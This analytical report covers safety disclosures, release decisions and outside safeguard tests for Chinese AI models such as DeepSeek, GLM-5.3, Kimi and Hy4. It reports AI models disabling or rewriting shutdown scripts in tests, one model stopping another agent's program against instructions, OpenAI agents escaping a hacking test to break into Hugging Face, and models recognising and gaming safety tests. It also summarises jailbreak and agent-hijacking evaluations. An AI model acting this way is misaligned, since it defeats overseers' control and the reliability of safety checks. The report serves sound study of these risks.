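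DeepSeek's best-known safety report mainly covers whether its model refuses harmful requests. The company released R1, its first widely used reasoning model, in January 2025 with a technical paper that contained no comparable safety report. The version *Nature* published that September added one, after the journal's referees asked for more information about safety. DeepSeek tested R1 on public and in-house sets of harmful requests, in multiple languages, and against "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and rated its safety higher when DeepSeek's external risk controls were added.

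In the paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. It also warned that further training could weaken the protections of a publicly available model. The better score applies only to DeepSeek's own service, so anyone running R1 on their own hardware gets the model that DeepSeek rated as moderate.

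The report came out eight months after R1's weights, so it could inform later releases but not the decision to publish R1. It included no uplift trials to measure how much R1 would help a novice carry out a biological or chemical attack.

DeepSeek has also published useful but incomplete information about its training data, which developers can filter for dangerous material. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that the company had explained how it acquired the data for V3, the model on which it built R1, but had not said which data it crawled from the web and which it took from existing public datasets. An outsider would need more detail to work out what dangerous material the model might have been trained on.

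DeepSeek has since paid more attention to how models behave when they act on their own. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task as intended. DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control.

### Z.ai and Alibaba

Z.ai and Alibaba have disclosed more about their precautions than about their test results. According to Thorbecke, Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. These reviews may well have included tests for dangerous capabilities, but their existence alone does not show what the reviewers tested or found.

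Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) lists three Z.ai employees as contributors, alongside five people from Concordia AI. This is strong evidence that Z.ai knows about the practices, but weaker evidence that it follows them, because employees can help write guidance for an industry before their own employer adopts it.

Thorbecke reports that Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and has kept a more powerful version closed. Alibaba had earlier published Qwen3Guard, a set of models that sort prompts and answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. The accompanying scores measure how well these filters recognise harmful text. Such a filter can be valuable in an online service, but its scores are little evidence of what Alibaba's main models could do without it.

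### Tencent's Hy4 system card

Tencent has published the fullest disclosure by a major Chinese developer, an 81-page system card for Hy4, a model that can interpret text, images and video. Thorbecke reports that the card includes third-party evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. It also describes Tencent's safety evaluation methods, the results and the known risks, according to *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

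Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November and said the weights and system card would follow within days. Both appeared on 20 November. WebWire's copy of the announcement, *Tencent Launches Hy4*, names cybersecurity and biological safety as priorities, so the company was addressing at least two of the severe risks that Western frameworks cover. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reported that Tencent had also limited the cybersecurity material in the training data.

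Tencent published the card at the same time as Hy4's weights, 16 days after people could first use the model. It could still restrict or withdraw Hy4 during those 16 days, but not once the weights were public, so the card was on time for the irreversible part of the release. This is better than what DeepSeek did with R1, although it gave outsiders no time to raise objections before people could download Hy4.

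The outside evaluations are the most important advance, because a developer has an interest in favourable results. Press coverage of the card left out the testers' names, their scores and other details that determine how much the evaluations add. Testers who choose their own methods and can try the model without its filters will learn more than testers who run an agreed set of questions through the public service. Control over publication also matters. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, it published the review itself. Tencent published the outside evaluations of Hy4 in its own card, which usually gives a developer more say over what readers see.

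Even a thorough evaluation of the flagship would leave questions about the other versions. Tencent also released the base model, which has not had the same safety training, so the standard model's refusal scores don't apply to it. According to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), the licence allows users to modify Hy4, and Tencent supplies resources to help them fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes). The most useful results for judging the open release would therefore show what Hy4 can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

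Tencent described the Hy4 card as a continuation of its practice of disclosing safety evaluations when it releases models. The SemiAnalysis figures suggest that this practice was recent, limited or not very informative. Up to mid-September 2026, the nine companies, Tencent among them, had only nine releases in total with a matched result available by launch. The Hy4 card is a marked improvement, and Tencent's next few releases will show whether such disclosure becomes routine.

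### Tests by Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has published the most extensive tests of Chinese models for severe risks. Its first technical report, from July 2025, runs to about 100 pages and covers 18 Chinese and Western models. The laboratory compared the results with the yellow and red lines in its framework and found that no model crossed a red line.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
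|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research and development without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most stayed below the yellow line; some reasoning models crossed it |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most stayed below the yellow line; some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most crossed the yellow line |
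| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line |

The biological and chemical result is the hardest to interpret. The laboratory said it would need to study in more detail how an attacker might use a model before making a stronger claim. Written tests can show that a model knows a lot about pathogens, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Three Western companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because of the same uncertainty.

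The laboratory's February 2026 update focused on five areas and left out biological and chemical risks, where the first report had been least conclusive. It made the cyber tests harder by adding 17 complex scenarios in realistic computer environments. It found that newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion than earlier generations, and that even slight contamination of a model's training data could affect how deceptively the model behaved. The second finding is especially relevant to open-weight models.

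Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed in his newsletter, Import AI, that the first report's concerns and results resembled those of Western researchers despite the countries' different political systems. The report is good evidence that Chinese researchers can carry out such tests and share many Western ideas about what to test for. It is much weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers test their own models, because the laboratory tested models that were already available. A DeepSeek or Alibaba model could appear in the results even if the company had never tested it.

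Other Chinese groups are doing similar work. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control. Concordia AI runs a platform that evaluates frontier models independently, and in August 2026 it reported that several had crossed a key threshold. Concordia uses different thresholds from Shanghai AI Laboratory, so those models had not necessarily crossed any of that laboratory's red lines, but the finding suggests that the reassuring results in the July 2025 table are out of date.

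### Safety teams and agents

Z.ai and Alibaba have safety teams, and Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance has a new safety department. This matters because ByteDance is one of China's largest AI developers and is not among the companies with a notable published evaluation. But the department is only weak evidence of testing for severe risks, because it could spend its time on fraud, privacy and prohibited content, which a company might also describe as *anquan* (safety or security). Better evidence would be a published evaluation from the department, or a product launch that it had the authority to delay.

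Developers also disclose little about the safety of AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found a documented safety framework for only one of the five from Chinese developers. The index cautioned that companies may have frameworks they have not made public, and five agents are too few for a precise comparison between countries. Across the whole survey, 25 of the 30 agents, including most of the Western ones, had no published results from internal safety tests.

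## Do Chinese developers hold back or delay models because of risk?

At least one Chinese developer has delayed a model because of risk. In August 2026, Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, citing the model's hacking ability. Moonshot and Tencent have each limited what a model can do in cybersecurity. Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed, though probably for commercial reasons. No Chinese developer is known to have cancelled a model because of test results.

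Release decisions are the best evidence of adoption because a company can lose users by delaying or withholding a model. Even a short delay matters when models come out quickly. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it led a widely watched coding leaderboard. GLM-5.3 followed four weeks later.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. In a Reuters report that day, Baptista and Chen compared it with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding software flaws and clearly worse at turning them into working attacks. It still scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building such attacks, up from 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

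Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The gain was only partly a surprise. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, suggests that the company wanted a model that could find flaws and got one that could also exploit them. If-then commitments are meant to deal with unexpected capabilities like this.

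Z.ai postponed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It gave launch partners early access and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, under what it called a "trusted access" programme. It also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the refusals come with the weights, and users can remove them with further training. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

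Z.ai made GLM-5.3's weights public on the evening of 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report from 29 August, says that Z.ai opened the download the night before. The US standards institute NIST also puts the release two weeks after 14 August, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian IT company noze, gives 25 August, based on the model's download page as it stood on 2 September. The dates may differ because Z.ai uploaded the files on 25 August and opened the page three days later.

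GLM-5.3's licence is close to the permissive MIT licence that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, but it adds one condition. If a company sells access to models and its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. In practice, the condition affects almost no one except the largest cloud companies. It has some safety value, because these companies can monitor what their customers do with a model. But it also gives Z.ai leverage over the companies best placed to undercut its own service, and it doesn't stop attackers who have the hardware to run the model themselves.

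Z.ai tied a delay and new restrictions to a measured capability, which counts as a changed release decision on the scale used here. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

The decision was limited, however. Z.ai announced the delay and its approximate end at the same time, before it had finished the assessments. A very bad result might still have changed the plan, but Z.ai had not said what result would do so, and it had no published framework in which outsiders could look up a threshold. The model card details GLM-5.3's benchmark scores but contains no findings from the two weeks of safety evaluation.

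Z.ai could still sell subscriptions and access through its own service during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists prices for both, and reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a plain MIT licence. By 2 September, noze had counted about 441,000 downloads of Flash and about 94,000 of the full model. Whether Flash's release weakened the precaution depends on how good Flash is at hacking, but the model card gives cyber scores only for the full model.

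DeepSeek's December 2026 policy shows what a rule for such cases could look like. GLM-5.3 would fall in the policy's strictest tier, L3, based on CyberGym, the test of finding flaws, where it scored above the leading American models. It would fall in L2 based on ExploitBench, where it beat the open-weight Kimi K3 but was far behind the American leaders. A company under commercial pressure would have a reason to prefer the second test. Even for an L2 model, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, DeepSeek would have to consider a phased release and get its ethics committee's approval. The policy also separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in phases, but nothing it has published requires it to do so again.

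### Why Z.ai waited

A delay alone would be weak evidence of concern about risk, because Chinese developers also hold back weights for other reasons. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six models from four developers that had not released the weights by early April, including Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The companies said the models needed more work. Delaying release also lets a developer sell access before competitors can host the model.

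Z.ai's restrictions on GLM-5.3 match the stated danger. The company reserved the exploit functions for verified users, which it would not have needed to do if it only wanted a few weeks of exclusive sales. But a warning about a model's hacking skill also advertises the model. Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Mythos and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. On the same day, it published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

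The government may also have played a part. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), citing Reuters, describes meetings in which officials and Chinese AI companies discussed export restrictions and licensing for advanced models. Reuters reported these meetings on 7 July, five weeks before the GLM-5.3 announcement. A developer that wants to keep publishing weights has good reason to show it can do so carefully. There is no public sign that an official asked Z.ai to wait.

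Z.ai probably delayed because it was concerned about misuse, or about being blamed for it, and commercial pressure probably kept the delay to two weeks.

### Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba

The other three developers have used methods that differ from Z.ai's in one important respect, which is what happens after the download.

| Measure | What remains once anyone can download the weights | Likeliest main motive |
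|---|---|---|
| Z.ai: two-week delay and trusted access for GLM-5.3 | Trained refusals, which users can remove | Safety, within commercial limits |
| Moonshot: reduced cyber capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro | The reduction, unless users retrain the model | Safety or regulation |
| Tencent: less cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data | The gap in the model's knowledge, unless users fill it | Safety, at a low commercial cost |
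| Alibaba: strongest model closed | Does not apply, since there is no download | Commerce |

Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Concordia AI, "Kimi curbs cyber offense", 29 October). For an open-weight model, this is a more serious measure than a short delay, because an attacker who strips out the refusals still has a weaker tool. It is probably also a bigger sacrifice for Moonshot, because finding and exploiting bugs takes some of the same skills as fixing them, and coding is one of the main things Kimi's users want.

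That makes a purely commercial motive unlikely, but it is hard to tell whether Moonshot was responding to safety concerns or to regulation. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries had proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malicious code and finding vulnerabilities. The proposal exempted technology already made public through open-source release, so it gave Moonshot little direct reason to weaken a model it meant to publish. A company might still want to avoid antagonizing officials. Scores from before and after the change would show how much capability Moonshot gave up, and whether the model also got worse at ordinary coding.

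Tencent acted earlier in the process, by limiting the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data. It chose the data before it had a finished model to test, so the measure was a general precaution rather than a response to an alarming result. Weak hacking ability would also put off few customers, because Tencent promoted Hy4 for its visual reasoning. For Z.ai and Moonshot, the same weakness would affect a main selling point. Safety is still the most plausible motive for Tencent's decision, especially as the company published outside evaluations of frontier risks with the model's weights.

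Alibaba's decision to keep its strongest model closed was probably commercial, though it is the easiest of these decisions to mistake for caution. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba had kept the weights of its top Qwen models private since late 2025. That was months before the alarm over hacking in the summer of 2026, and Alibaba has a business reason to keep them private because it sells access to models through its cloud business. The policy reduces the same risks whatever the motive, but a developer that keeps a model closed to make money may open it if that becomes more profitable.

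### Were they copying American developers?

American developers had already restricted powerful models. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software. Neither company has announced an end to these limits, whereas Z.ai's main restriction lasted two weeks.

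The US government imposed some of the restrictions itself. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Later that month, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry about how to measure AI risk. Chinese developers therefore had no settled American practice to adopt.

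The day after the American order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with a statement supporting "radical openness", in which it argued that frontier intelligence should not be a privilege that a few can revoke. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) interprets the statement as aimed at the Anthropic case. Two months later, however, Z.ai was restricting part of a model.

There is good evidence that Z.ai borrowed the form of its scheme from Anthropic. Baptista and Chen point out that Z.ai's promise to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process" echoed the language of Glasswing. Both schemes begin with selected partners and present the model as a tool for defenders. Wagner called Z.ai's version "a kind of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics". The Chinese industry was also familiar with Mythos, and in June the security company 360 had said that its own vulnerability-finding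 system was equivalent.

Z.ai's model had become good at building attacks, and a careful company might have paused even if Glasswing had never existed. The shared danger probably explains why Z.ai acted in August, though imitation explains much of how it acted. The case for imitation is weaker for Moonshot and Tencent, because companies that publish their weights have their own reason to weaken a model. Unlike Anthropic, they cannot leave its hacking skills intact and control who uses them.

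American companies have since gone further than any Chinese developer is known to have gone. 刘's article about DeepSeek's policy reports that OpenAI said on 18 November it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Delaying training is far more disruptive than going two weeks without a download page, because it affects every later product.

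### The argument over open weights

Z.ai's choice satisfied neither side of a dispute about whether developers should publish such models at all. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in this view, but people without that interest share the concern. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks, and it proposes tiers of access instead of a simple choice between open and closed.

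The technical part of the critics' case is hard to dispute. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both point out that users can remove the safeguards of a model like GLM-5.2. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, concludes that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that developers control. If an American company refuses to help an attacker, the attacker may download a Chinese model instead.

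Supporters of open weights answer that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Their best example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts downloadable AI models. OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into the company's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, because questions about an attack look much the same whether they come from the victim or the attacker. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

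Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, uses the episode to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. The headline is overstated, since Axios reports that GLM-5.2 helped investigate a breach that had already happened. But the argument is still sound, because the breach came from a closed developer's own agents and a safeguard that blocks the victim's requests does harm.

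The episode is weaker evidence for publishing weights. If Hugging Face had already been vetted to use an American model without the usual safeguards, it might not have needed a Chinese one. But vetting takes time, and a company under attack has little of it. Small companies and volunteer programmers are also less likely to have been vetted in advance. Z.ai makes this argument for GLM-5.3, saying that smaller security teams and open-source maintainers should have advanced tools too. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. DeepSeek adds in its policy that defenders can run open models on their own machines and that outsiders can inspect how the models behave.

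An attacker can use a newly found flaw at once, while a defender has to write a fix and then wait for users to install it. Glasswing and Z.ai's delay were both meant to give defenders a head start by restricting access, but two weeks is very little time to repair widely used software. A longer delay by one company would achieve less if a rival published an equally capable model in the meantime. The British government's AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, so even the stricter American limits may keep a given ability from becoming widely available for only a few months.

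The danger can also be overstated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 from July, in which the model did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. This result was a good reason for calm about Kimi K3, but a much weaker one for calm about GLM-5.3 a month later, after Anthropic's tests found that it completed full exploits nearly as often as an early version of Mythos.

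The dispute over open release does not split neatly by country, and Beijing has not settled it. At the World AI Conference in July, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the pace of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider open distribution of those models an unacceptable risk. It also lists the benefits of openness to China, including that foreign companies build on Chinese technology and may come to view the country more favourably. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts nevertheless thought the rules might soon change. Safety may not be the main reason for any such change. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines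 World AI Conference* found it unclear whether the talk of restrictions reflected worry about how AI systems behave or fear that Chinese know-how would leak abroad.

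## Do the safeguards on Chinese models work when outsiders test them?

Safeguards on the leading Chinese models block many openly malicious requests, but their strength varies widely between models. DeepSeek's safeguards have failed almost completely under attack, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted publicly known attacks fairly well. The best American models are still harder to misuse, especially for biology, though the size of the gap depends partly on how testers set up the comparison.

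Safeguards include refusals trained into the model and filters on the developer's online service. People who download the weights do not get the filters. Much of the dispute over outside tests is about which of these safeguards the tester left in place.

### American and British government tests

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, first evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It listed security weaknesses and censorship as possible risks to users and to the United States. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that the model's overall capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier.

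CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, gave much more detail on safeguards. CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. It compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus from the US, and with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from China.

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, asked first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public ones | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
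| Building exploits as an agent | 10 tasks, each with up to 300 turns | Never refused |
| Sensitive biological questions | A private set of questions, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones |
| Agent hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents | No successful attack |
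| Agent hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated search for attacks that work on the particular model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than the American closed ones |

GLM-5.2 usually refused openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build a working exploit when the task came without a stated bad purpose. Defenders also build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so a developer cannot simply train a model to refuse all such work. Z.ai later addressed this problem by reserving GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but only on its own service.

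The biology result is harder to interpret because CAISI measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong answer would count against the model. The set of cyber requests is also small enough that a single request shifts the refusal rate by more than three percentage points. The hijacking tests, where GLM-5.2 did best, show whether an attacker can turn a user's own agent against that user, which has little to do with whether the user can get help with a weapon.

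CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The institutes published the assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's launch. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July.

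How much this matters depends on how good Kimi K3 is at hacking. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never achieved the most severe outcome. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
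|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10 for the two most reliable |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |

Even one success in ten attempts is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. However, the simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was built with a route to the end.

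The American models ran with their filters off in this test, so the scores compare hacking ability. They do not show whether an ordinary customer could get the same help from an American service.

The British institute's estimate that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability fits CAISI's findings. CAISI rated the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In overall capability, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was therefore nearer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. The size of the gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In CAISI's results on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, and Mythos Preview, which few organisations could use, scored 57.2%.

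### DeepSeek under attack

The weakest results for a leading Chinese model come from *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), by the American research non-profit FAR.AI. It reports that attackers with little skill bypassed DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts on every subject tested, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. DeepSeek had also not fixed a publicly known weakness of the previous model.

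A newer version of the same model did better, though not well. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the August version with the April one, and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia found that safety had improved substantially since April, but the August model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to its responses. Adding filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but an 18-point gain would offset less than half of even the smallest fall.

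Concordia AI rated the DeepSeek model's dangerous capabilities below those of the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help with problems such as a failed laboratory procedure. DeepSeek's safeguards are weaker, but because its model is also less dangerous, the company has some time to improve them.

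DeepSeek paid for the assessment. Concordia says the two agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. A company that commissions several assessments can still choose which testers to hire again, but the published results are unflattering enough that it is hard to read them as a favour to a client.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Individual assessments like these go out of date with the next model. Concordia AI tries to solve this with its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which runs a common set of tests on models from 15 leading developers, American as well as Chinese. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, Concordia scores a model's capability and its safety, meaning how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or behaves honestly. It combines the two scores into a risk index, which is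 highest for capable models with poor safeguards.

The two scores can offset each other, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to Concordia's summary of the first report, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, GPT-5 scored 71.5 on a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences, which raises its capability score in biology. This was the best result of any model and close to the human experts' 79. But only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 for resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak, so OpenAI's models had a low risk index despite their knowledge. Tencent's Hunyuan models, by contrast, showed a steep rise in biological risk.

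Concordia also identifies a "risk frontier", made up of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose one model scores 70 for capability and 40 for safety, while another scores 60 and 50. The second is not on the frontier, because the first is more capable and less safe. A third model that scores 80 for capability and 70 for safety would be on the frontier, because neither of the others is more capable. Most models on the frontier in the first report were reasoning models, which had become much more capable than others without becoming safer.

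The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index of any model so far had risen over the past year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Because these figures track the worst model to date, they can never fall. The trends for each developer better show whether typical safeguards improved. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, risks rose and then declined in the three misuse areas.

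In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving more generally, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier for developers to work on. They can collect harmful questions, train the model to refuse them, and put a filter in front of the service. Filters help much less when a model misreports its own work halfway through a long task. In its first report, Concordia had already found weak results on honesty, which it treats as an early warning of loss of control. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, and 30% scored below 50.

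Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the monitor at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. The August update, in which several models crossed a key threshold, also reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17% to 50% rise in the first report. Some of that difference could come from the new version of the monitor, so it would be unwise to treat the two reports' figures as a single trend. The update appeared on 12 August, two days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so that model's gains in hacking cannot explain the rise.

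### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually check for loss of control by putting a model in an invented situation and observing what it does. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 such evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026, without funding from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that when the model was warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

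Concordia AI found that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. The 40% is close to the other group's 39%, probably by coincidence, since the groups tested different models. Both found that a simple measure greatly reduced the problem without eliminating it.

Both groups also warned that the models often seemed to recognise the tests. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, had studied this "evaluation awareness" a few months earlier. It used a version of a well-known test from Anthropic, in which a model learns that its goals or its continued operation are under threat. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives these scores:

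| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese figures had been close to zero only months earlier. Neo Research attributed the rise to the models' growing general ability, and DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. If that is right, the developer deserves no credit for a low score, and the score is unlikely to stay low. DeepSeek V4 Pro did sometimes write in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

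Evaluation awareness makes good results less reliable, as the *International AI Safety Report* warned. It also makes bad results slightly less reliable, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction might play along. The problem is worst for well-known tests, which may be described in a model's training data, and Concordia AI saw awareness most often on tests of that type. It affects jailbreak results much less, because a detailed and correct answer about a pathogen reveals the same information whether or not the model recognized the test.

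This awareness also makes comparisons between countries less reliable. Claude, an American model, had the highest awareness score in Neo Research's study, so a good result for Claude on a similar test of control deserves at least as much suspicion as one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

### Are the tests fair?

CAISI is part of the government of the United States, China's main rival, and its results enter a hostile debate. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued a joint report that compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid to remove. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) contains a translation of an American think tank's report that urges the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, to publish a security assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of release. In an introduction, the Chinese editors argue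 that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby Washington to suppress China.

They were writing about the think tank, but CAISI invites the same suspicion. Its evaluation of Chinese models went well beyond safety, testing them for censorship and discussing their cost and popularity. Several of its main tests are private, which keeps developers from training on the questions but also prevents Chinese researchers from repeating the work.

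The GLM-5.2 assessment shows few signs of bias. CAISI called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and reported that no public hijacking attack had worked on it. It reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to check that it was running the model properly. It also used Z.ai's preferred prompt for mathematics, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower. The Kimi K3 evaluation found that the model was far behind, which would have been little help to anyone with a political interest in alarming the public.

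A better objection is that, in the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with filters, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without any. It disclosed this and warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. Its method is right for finding out what someone could do with a downloaded model, but it cannot show whether Anthropic trains refusals better than Z.ai does, because the filters contribute to Anthropic's result. To separate the effects of training and filters, a tester would have to run every model with and without filters, as Concordia did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

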